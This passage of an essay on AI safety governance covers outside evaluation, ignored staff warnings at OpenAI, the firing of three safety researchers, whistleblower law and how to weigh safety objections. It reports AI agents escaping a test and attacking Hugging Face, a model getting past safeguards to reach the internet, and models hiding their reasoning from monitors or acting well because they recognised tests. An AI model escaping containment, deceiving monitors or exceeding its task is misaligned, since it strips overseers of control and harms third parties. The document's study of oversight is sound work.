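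Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and publish safety frameworks and summaries of the results. It proposes a federal law that would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice expects developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access but does not define "appropriate", and it lets a company's own employees assess its compliance.

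Until such a law exists, even a body with the authority to request an outside review may not use it. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. SecureBio reviewed one chapter under its own agreement with the company. A law requiring developers to engage an evaluator would guarantee some review, but a developer that still chose the evaluator and the questions could comply by hiring a lenient firm to examine its strongest chapter.

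## Warnings, refusals and dismissals at AI developers

An assessor who works in a developer's office still depends on what employees will tell her, and they have more to lose than she does. In 2026, employees at AI companies, mostly at OpenAI, objected in e-mails, petitions, resignation essays and conversations with reporters. Almost everything known about these disputes comes from the people involved or from the press.

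### Two warnings about monitoring

At the end of September 2026, the New York Times reported, in an article republished by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

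The Times had seen the messages, so its story is better documented than most accounts of ignored warnings. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some of its AI development. His quoted reply neither confirmed nor denied the exchange.

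It is uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the events, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, but by then OpenAI knew what the monitors should look for, and the result doesn't show how often they would flag harmless activity.

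The executives told the employees about the schedule but did not say they were wrong. The employees had therefore already received a written reply, the second rung of the ladder described at the start, and it did them no good. A right to a reply is worth having only if the reply must address the objection. Here it would have had to explain how OpenAI was monitoring the tests, why that monitoring was enough and who had accepted the risk.

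Outsiders who reported security flaws had mixed experiences too. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

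On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin, they complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the two employees' warnings, and they asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from tests in the weeks before the July attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is making two claims, one for unfair business practices and one for creating a public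 nuisance. It also explains that the "80 known incidents" mentioned by the attorney general, Rob Bonta, are occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks.

Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In a fuller reply, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

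California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. A trial could also bring out how executives handled warnings that never reached the press, which might be the most useful result for anyone studying dissent.

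### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. DT Next attributes the decision to security concerns raised by the company's own researchers, and ITPro reports that the model had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. In this case, OpenAI acted on its internal review and gave up the launch of its most advanced product.

The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. With lawmakers and reporters watching, executives had good reason to listen to an objection that they might have dismissed in the spring. The published accounts don't identify the researchers, describe what power they had or report whether any executive resisted them. Holding back a release leaves open whether employees may keep using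 the model.

The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to release it. Quiet successes and mistaken warnings rarely reach the press, so news reports are as one-sided as inquiries held after disasters.

This can mislead badly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that employees at the leading developers raise 200 serious warnings in a year, of which 20 are correct. The companies act on 15 of the correct warnings and ignore five, two of which are followed by accidents. They also act on 30 mistaken warnings and ignore the other 150. Nine in ten warnings are therefore wrong, and the companies act on three-quarters of the correct ones. But if reporters learn only about the two accidents, it will look as if employees are always right and companies never listen. The real figures could be much worse for the companies. To find out, somebody would need a record of objections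 written before anyone knew how they turned out.

### Leaving in protest, and staying

An employee who resigns over safety gives up her pay and colleagues, so it is hard to dismiss her as someone playing a role. But she also loses her access to the systems and her place in the next review.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after METR published its August report on the OpenAI agents. He warned in a widely shared message that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing" AI research after he left, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. He may have influenced them, but so may the July attack and a petition already circulating among their employees.

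David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Business Today, he argues that AI companies still develop their systems by trial and error, when they should have safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation. He believes the problem lies deeper than "specific rules or new laws". Business Today reports no reply from OpenAI.

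NASA's history supports Robinson on this point, because the agency wrote a formal dissent procedure after Columbia and its head was still complaining about its leadership in 2026. Yet safety reviews have difficulty handling an objection to a culture. A review can establish in three days whether a package server is open, but not whether a culture is broken. The closest substitute is to examine particular habits, such as whether managers answered last year's objections and what happened to the people who raised them.

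Many more employees object without leaving. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, said she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. These signatures can be counted, but signing the petition is not the same as objecting to a particular model.

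The number of objectors is much less clear in a November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some of these models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

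An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed the substance of the report in the replies she quoted. Two dozen people could be a small minority, and "many" might mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Casar as saying that Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly. If they testified, others could question them about what they had seen.

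Mills also described a debate inside both companies about keeping future models for internal use only. Doing so could weaken critics whose power applies to releases, since they would have no release to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been its technical contact for METR during the investigation of the July attack. Balesni studied whether models behave as intended. He and Korbak also worked on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning.

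The dispute was mainly about monitorability. Over the summer, some people at AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

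Korbak was arguing with colleagues about METR's access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders would not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's internal chat and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

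On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On the phones, the staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later, the company called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

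Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express reproduced.

| Subject | The researchers' letter | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They acted within the company's norms as these stood at the time | They violated clear policies on sensitive information, and the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covers |
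| Safety concerns | The dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak | The decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, and OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for that |
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their work, and Balesni kept his managers informed | Many researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations |
| Outside assessors | OpenAI should not use the dismissals as a pretext to drop them | OpenAI is finalising contracts with them |
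| Monitorability | Developers should not reduce it further while they rely on it for safety | Preserving it requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI |

The two sides agree about nearly everything on policy, and OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors in November. The two sides disagree about what the researchers did and why OpenAI dismissed them.

OpenAI's account is plausible in some respects. While looking for a leak, the company found that employees had been messaging the suspected source on an unapproved app with disappearing messages. The three had also criticised the company openly for some time. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, and there are no reports of mass dismissals, which suggests that the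 company was not punishing dissent as such.

OpenAI has not given a clear public account of what the researchers did. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company found a "pattern of misconduct", without details. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak as saying he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she told the company at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it remains unclear what the problem was.

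All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The dispute is harder to settle because the researchers can no longer use the deleted messages to show that they shared nothing confidential.

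Balesni wrote that he believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In a later post, he wrote that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people. That is also possible, and it would explain why the stated reasons seem so disconnected.

The dismissals could silence other employees whatever the motive, because those employees can't know what it was. They know that three prominent critics with outside contacts lost their jobs on one afternoon, and that nobody has explained which contact broke which rule. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang warning the remaining staff that they could be next, "without being told why". Korbak says former colleagues have told the three they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. This is second-hand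 evidence from people with a grievance, and only an anonymous survey could show how widespread the fear is.

Staff may also remember an older case. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

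### Confidentiality and contact with outsiders

A safety researcher sometimes needs to talk to people outside the company. Korbak had to speak to METR to help it read the logs. Balesni wanted competing companies to agree on a common limit, which no company can arrange alone. Outsiders may also notice a flaw that everyone inside has learned to overlook.

A company has good reasons to restrict such talk. A model's design may have taken years of work, and a rival who learns it can save most of that time. Spies may also want the design. Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Secrecy about designs can also help safety if it slows the spread of a technique that makes models harder to monitor.

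The researchers in this case were worried about a design that lets a model think without writing, which was also a commercially valuable secret. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR's embedded team. METR can still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but an employee who thinks a planned design will make the reasoning unreadable can't show METR the plan.

Anthropic's rule is at least clear to employees. The OpenAI researchers say the company was still writing its policies while Korbak was working with METR. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, but that this did not protect him when investigators objected to the app and its settings. Permission to talk to someone is of little use to an employee if it doesn't specify what she may share and how.

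Unclear rules harm both the company and its staff. A cautious researcher will tell the assessor less than she is allowed to, so the company pays for an assessment that misses what its own staff know. Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". A less cautious researcher will guess, and may give away a real secret. The company then has to punish her for breaking a rule she can plausibly say she never saw.

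Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule could list whom employees may contact, what they must leave out and which channels they should use, and name someone who answers doubtful cases within a day. It should also state that nobody will lose their job over a contact that followed the rule. But if someone has to approve every message, an investigation with thousands of log files will be very slow.

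Employees will hesitate to criticise managers who can read every message to an assessor, but if the messages disappear, neither the company nor the employee can later prove what was in them. One compromise would be an archive that only a lawyer acting for the board could open, and only after someone had stated a specific suspicion in writing. None of the developers discussed here has announced such an arrangement.

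### What the law protects

An employee who loses her job after an objection can turn to the law, but much depends on whom she told.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and includes protections specifically for AI developers' staff. In the European Union, the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The table gives the bill's terms as introduced.

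| | Who has protection | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A lawsuit, with court orders against the employer and payment of legal fees |
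| EU directive | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Interim relief and compensation, under each country's law |
| Federal bill | Employees, former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

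SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports such a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists, so she doesn't lose her protection if she is wrong. The engineer with the package server might not qualify, because her job may not make her responsible for critical safety incidents and so far she has only a doubt about a server. An older section of California's labour code protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a leaky test environment may not break any law.

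The law favours dissenters more once they get to court. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate and independent reason. If she also broke a company rule, the company can't win merely by pointing to that. The EU directive also puts the burden of justifying the dismissal on the employer.

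In the dispute over the three OpenAI researchers, which recipients the law covers could matter more than the burden of proof. SB 53 may cover any warning they gave a superior about a specific catastrophic danger, but it does not cover a message to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority or a colleague. The federal bill has the same gap. A researcher therefore has more legal protection when she reports her employer to the attorney general than when she answers a question from an assessor her employer invited in. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding accredited assessors to the covered recipients, provided the assessors also had a duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

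The European rules cover more people and allow an employee to go public if, for example, the authorities have failed to act on her report or the danger is imminent. Anyone with a professional connection to a model's developer can report to the AI Office, anonymously if they wish. But a person who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract would probably struggle to get her job back under European employment law. She could use the European channel to get a problem investigated and rely mainly on SB 53 for protection at home.

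When Anthropic listed its shares, its employees gained further protection under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law could protect an employee who believed the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who thought an honestly described model was too dangerous.

### What companies promise their own staff

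Company policies usually cover more people and more kinds of concern than the law does. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024 that gives staff an anonymous reporting line and forbids retaliation. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the responsible officer. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements until May 2024, when it stopped after press reports that those who refused could lose their shares. Robinson and Coxon left after these changes, when employees could criticise either company without the same threat to money they had already earned.

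SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and pass reports to its officers and directors every quarter. Such a channel might have helped the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring, because the directors would have heard about the warning without relying on the executives who had set it aside. But a quarterly summary can reach directors after the test is over.

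A company's own promise is weak because the company decides whether it has kept it. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, based on an unpublished investigation it ran itself. Casar and his colleagues asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, but OpenAI would say that it already makes that promise and that these three employees were not such whistleblowers. An outside arbitrator could test that claim without publishing the company's secrets if they could read the investigation file in confidence, hear both sides and order reinstatement.

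## How to tell a useful objection from obstruction

An employee who is protected from dismissal can object, but her managers still have to decide whether the objection is worth a delay. Many will rely on experience, and may have come to believe that teams that argue a lot do badly. Researchers have tested that belief on thousands of teams.

### Do teams that argue do worse?

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask team members how often they disagree about the work, which they call task conflict, and how much friction or anger they have with each other, which they call relationship conflict. Some also ask about process conflict, or disagreement over who does what. They then compare the answers with measures of team performance, such as supervisor ratings, grades or profits.

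Three analyses found no overall performance benefit from task conflict, although management textbooks around 2000 taught that it mostly helps a team and that relationship conflict hurts it. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled 30 studies and found that both kinds of conflict were associated with worse performance, to about the same degree. A larger analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), reprinted in de Wit's *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013), covered 8,880 groups and found no overall link between task conflict and performance. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, has since added many newer studies and found a weak negative link. The table gives the correlations with performance, which can range from −1 to 1.

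| Meta-analysis | Size | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 | Not covered |
| de Wit | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.33 |

A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The correlation also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task conflict lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of them, and in de Wit's analysis the correlation was 0.09 for top management teams and −0.21 for teams lower in the organization. Decision quality is the measure closest to what a safety review needs, and Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 for it. But only eight samples measured it, and the confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.67, so the effect could be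 harmful or very helpful.

Task conflict looks worse when it comes with personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −0.35 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were closely linked and −0.10 where they were not. De Wit found the same pattern but warns that it comes from comparing studies, so it doesn't prove that a particular team with both kinds of conflict will suffer.

These correlations don't show that disagreement causes bad results. De Dreu and Weingart point out that failure is frustrating and may lead people to question the plan and blame each other. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a more negative correlation with performance when researchers measured both at the same time, and when team members rated their own performance. People who have just argued may give their team a lower mark even if it performed no worse.

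Hard projects can also draw more objections and fail more often. Suppose a company runs 1,000 hard projects and 1,000 easy ones. Critics object to 600 of the hard projects and cut the failure rate of those projects from 40% to 30%. They object to 100 of the easy ones and cut the failure rate of those from 10% to 5%. Objections help both kinds of project, yet 26% of projects with an objection fail, compared with 19% of the others, because critics object mostly to hard projects. A manager who looks only at the totals may wrongly conclude that objections make projects more likely to fail.

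The questionnaires also measure how much a team disagrees, not whether anyone was right. A team that delays a launch to fix a flaw may get a poor rating for missing its date, and the accident it prevented will not appear in the data.

### How managers judge people who challenge them

A manager's opinion of the critic may be no more reliable than his memory of past projects. Burris (2012) studied how managers respond to employees who speak up, using one field study and two experiments. The field study collected data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants, according to the Institute for PR's *Topic: Upward Communication*. Burris distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less, partly because the challengers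 seemed less loyal and more threatening.

On its own, the field study might mean only that poor performers complain more. The experiments make that less likely, because an experimenter can vary how an employee speaks and keep everything else the same. But the findings may not apply to safety reviews, because restaurant managers don't run them and a company that pays people to object may be used to hearing objections.

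An objection to a launch is nearly always a challenge, but the engineer with the package server might get a better hearing if she presented her doubt as a defence of the company's existing rule that test environments must be isolated. That would be sensible of her, but reviewers who listen only to tactful critics will miss warnings from the others.

Good personal relations may not solve the problem either. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) distinguish suggestions for improvement (promotive voice) from warnings of harm (prohibitive voice), which include safety objections. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study of such warnings. Employees who felt close to their leaders did not speak up more, and the leaders were not more receptive to them, though the researchers had expected both. An executive who sincerely invites concerns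 may therefore still hear too few of them.

Managers and employees may disagree about whether anyone objected. Burris, Detert and Romney (2013), in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, compared employees' and managers' accounts of how much the employees spoke up, and examined how the gap related to performance ratings and dismissals. An engineer may believe she has raised a concern about the package server three times, while her manager remembers a passing remark. A written record would at least settle whether she objected and how often.

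### Five questions about an objection

Impressions of the critic are unreliable, so a company needs questions about the objection itself. The five below are reasonable, but a good critic can raise an objection that fails all of them.

One test is whether the objection names the claim it attacks. The safety team can't check "This release is unsafe", but it can check "The safety case says that the model contacted no outside computer, and the gateway logs can't show that." However, people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is, so the earliest warning may be the vaguest. An obstructive critic can also pass this test easily by attacking a different claim every day.

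**Does the critic say what evidence would settle the objection?** An objection that no result can answer could hold up a launch forever. "Prove that there is no route to the internet" comes close to this, because nobody can list every possible route. "Show that the package server refuses to fetch a package it doesn't have" is a fair request. Sometimes the critic can't see the system well enough to propose a test, or nobody has invented one. For example, METR's worry that Claude Opus 4.6 may have behaved well only because it recognised its tests was reasonable, even though no quick experiment could remove it. In such cases, the two sides can agree on a result that would make the suspected problem more or less likely, and leave the rest to the decision-maker's judgement.

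**Has it been answered?** Reviewers can't reopen every settled question before each launch, but they can check whether an objection has ever been answered. This is a better test than whether the objection is new, because people repeat objections mainly when nobody has answered them. An objection that reviewers rightly dismissed for last year's model may also be correct for its successor. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, for example, covers only a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and some additional training.

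**Is the delay in proportion to the harm?** As the false-alarm calculation showed, even a doubtful warning can justify a short hold. But a critic who asks for two months when three days would do is asking too much. She may not know how disruptive a delay would be, though, and the company can make it more disruptive. If the marketing department announces a launch date before the review is over, a three-day hold becomes embarrassing, and the critic gets blamed for a problem she didn't create.

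One sign of a useful objection is that the person raising it will accept a fair resolution. It helps to ask before the test whether they would. If an engineer agrees that a closed server would satisfy her, sees proof that it was closed, and then demands something unrelated, her colleagues have reason to lose patience. If the team offers no proof and says only that it is confident, she is right to persist. She can also accept a resolution without agreeing with it, by letting the launch go ahead and leaving her disagreement on record.

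Good objections can fail these questions, so it is safer to use the answers to improve an objection than to reject it. The answers can also help reviewers decide how much time to give it. An objection that names a specific claim and a three-day test may justify a three-day hold, while a vague one might initially deserve only an hour's conversation.

### Judging the objection or the person

There is a strong case for ignoring who made an objection when the objection can be checked. If someone asks whether a package server fetches files from the internet, the answer is the same whether they are a respected engineer, a rival for the safety lead's job or an intern. Burris's results suggest that managers give lower ratings to people who challenge them, so judging only the objection removes one source of error. It also protects difficult people, who may notice things that their more agreeable colleagues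 overlook.

The rule works less well when checking is slow or expensive. A network specialist's hunch about a server is better evidence than a lawyer's. The pattern of objections also matters, because someone could obstruct a project with thirty objections that each look reasonable alone and take half a day to answer. Together they would use up fifteen working days, and a reviewer who considered them one at a time would miss the problem.

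A company can allow for this without deciding that anyone is a troublemaker. It could consider the objector's expertise when deciding how soon to review an objection, while still reviewing every one. It could also ask someone with many open objections to rank them by importance, which an honest critic can do and may welcome. If she ranks the package server twenty-third, her colleagues learn that she considers it less important than her other concerns higher on the list.

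### Scoring critics' track records

A company that keeps a record of objections will be tempted to score the people who make them. Scores would have some value because critics seldom learn how often they are right. A critic might learn, for example, that the objections she calls "almost certain" are right about 40% of the time.

One common method is the Brier score. A critic states the probability that a flaw exists, and the scorer squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the flaw exists and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the engineer says 20%, she scores 0.04 if the server is closed and 0.64 if it is open. If she believes the probability is 20%, her expected score is 0.16 if she says so, 0.20 if she says 0%, and 0.25 if she says 50%. Her expected score is therefore best when she reports what she believes, so she can raise an unlikely danger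 without exaggerating its probability.

Objections are rare, which makes it hard to judge critics by their track records. In the false-alarm calculation, one critic is right in 27% of her warnings and the other in 8%. After ten warnings each, the better critic has about a 20% chance of having been right at most once, and the worse critic has about a 20% chance of having been right at least twice. Even ten warnings can take a long time to collect. The whole US nuclear regulator received only two or three formal differing opinions a year.

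Outcomes can mislead as well. A warning may look unnecessary if the company repairs the flaw and no accident follows, and the critic looks wrong if the company ignores the warning and is lucky. A fair score would depend on whether a test confirmed the flaw, but that leaves out every objection that nobody tested. Managers could then limit a critic's record by refusing to run the tests she asks for.

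If pay or promotion depended on scores, critics would also change what they say. A critic gets the best expected Brier score by reporting her true estimate, even if it is 2%. But a manager who counts only hits and misses will punish her for reporting a 2% chance of catastrophe, because 49 times out of 50 the catastrophe won't happen. Critics would learn to report small, certain faults. The company would also lose people who are mistaken but useful, like some of the dissenters in the hidden-profile experiments.

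Private feedback avoids most of this. A critic could see her own scores, and the company could publish how often each kind of objection, such as a doubt about isolation, turned out to be correct. If one in three doubts about isolation were correct, the next person to raise one would be heard sooner, whatever her own record.

### When the defenders obstruct

A project's defenders can also waste time, and they usually control the data. Suppose the safety team has two weeks before launch and takes ten days to answer an engineer's objection. That leaves four days for a three-day test, so any problem the test finds will look like a last-minute obstacle. People will blame the engineer for the delay, even though the team used most of the time.

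The same five questions apply to the defenders with small changes.

| Asked of the critic | Asked of the defender |
|---|---|
| Which claim do you doubt? | Does your reply address that claim? |
| What evidence would settle it? | Have you handed over the evidence you hold? |
| Is the objection new? | Is the reply new, or does it repeat the safety case? |
| Is the delay in proportion to the harm? | Is your reason for refusing the test in proportion to the harm? |
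| What result would make you withdraw? | What result would make you postpone the launch? |

A team defending a launch may have good reasons for not answering an objection fully or on time. If customer privacy prevents it from sharing data, it could let someone with the right clearance look at the data. If it is dealing with a more urgent flaw, it could ask for more time and delay the launch by the same number of days. A rule that a late reply automatically extends the hold on the launch would remove most of the benefit of stalling.

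If a company records how often a critic's warnings prove wrong, it should also record how often the defending team's reassurances do. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its first reassurance to METR about Claude Opus 4's training, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

### How safety engineers record doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems, treats a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence supporting those. Anyone with a doubt can attach it to a particular claim or step of reasoning as a "defeater".

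The engineers then investigate. If they find evidence against the doubt, they add it to the tree and leave the doubt in place so that the next reader can see both. If they find that the doubt is correct, they change the system or the argument. If they can't settle it, they have to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept and write down their reasons.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a record of a message the model sent to an outside computer. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. The engineer's objection to the package server is the second kind. She can't show that the model sent anything, but if traffic can leave through that server, a clean log from the main gateway is weak evidence that it sent nothing. A manager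 who tells her to come back when she has found a leak is asking for a rebuttal when she has already given a good reason for doubt.

The method depends on a safety case that sets out its reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without a connecting argument. This leaves a critic no reasoning step to attack. They also complain that safety cases for frontier AI tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in older industries work on the case from the start of development. If critics record their doubts only in the final fortnight, most will be too expensive to act on, and the record may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

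They are also sceptical of the risk case, a separate argument that a system is dangerous. The people who proposed it for older industries meant it to replace the safety case, and Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. A risk case from an outside assessor might still be useful, but defeaters have a practical advantage because an executive can see exactly which part of the developer's argument each doubt would damage.

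It is uncertain how much any of this improves decisions. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. They add that such evidence is hard to collect because accidents are rare. Recording defeaters is sensible, but there is also little evidence that it works.

### Two objections in the record

The engineer can now enter the doubt in an objection record, with launch 14 days away. On the same day, a colleague who helped run the evaluations enters a vaguer concern, writing only that the results look "too clean". The dates and powers below are illustrative.

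| | The package server | "Too clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model contacted no outside computer during the tests | None at first; after an interview, that the logs contain everything the model did |
| Objection | The server may fetch from the internet, and the gateway logs may not show what went through it | Two long tests have very few log entries |
| Test | Read the server's settings and their history; if fetching was on, spend three days checking whether a request can carry a message out | Compare the logs with the model's full transcripts, which takes half a day |
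| Deadline | Settings by day 2, test on days 3 to 5 | Interview by day 2, comparison by day 4 |
| Reply | The safety team hands over the settings, which show that fetching was on | The safety team hands over the logs and transcripts |
| Decider | The executive who approves the release, by day 6 | A reviewer from outside the safety team, by day 5 |
| Appeal | To the board's safety committee, which answers by day 8; the hold continues until then | To the same executive, without a hold |
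| Later check | After six months, on the server and on the engineer's treatment at work | After three months, on whether he still has the doubt |

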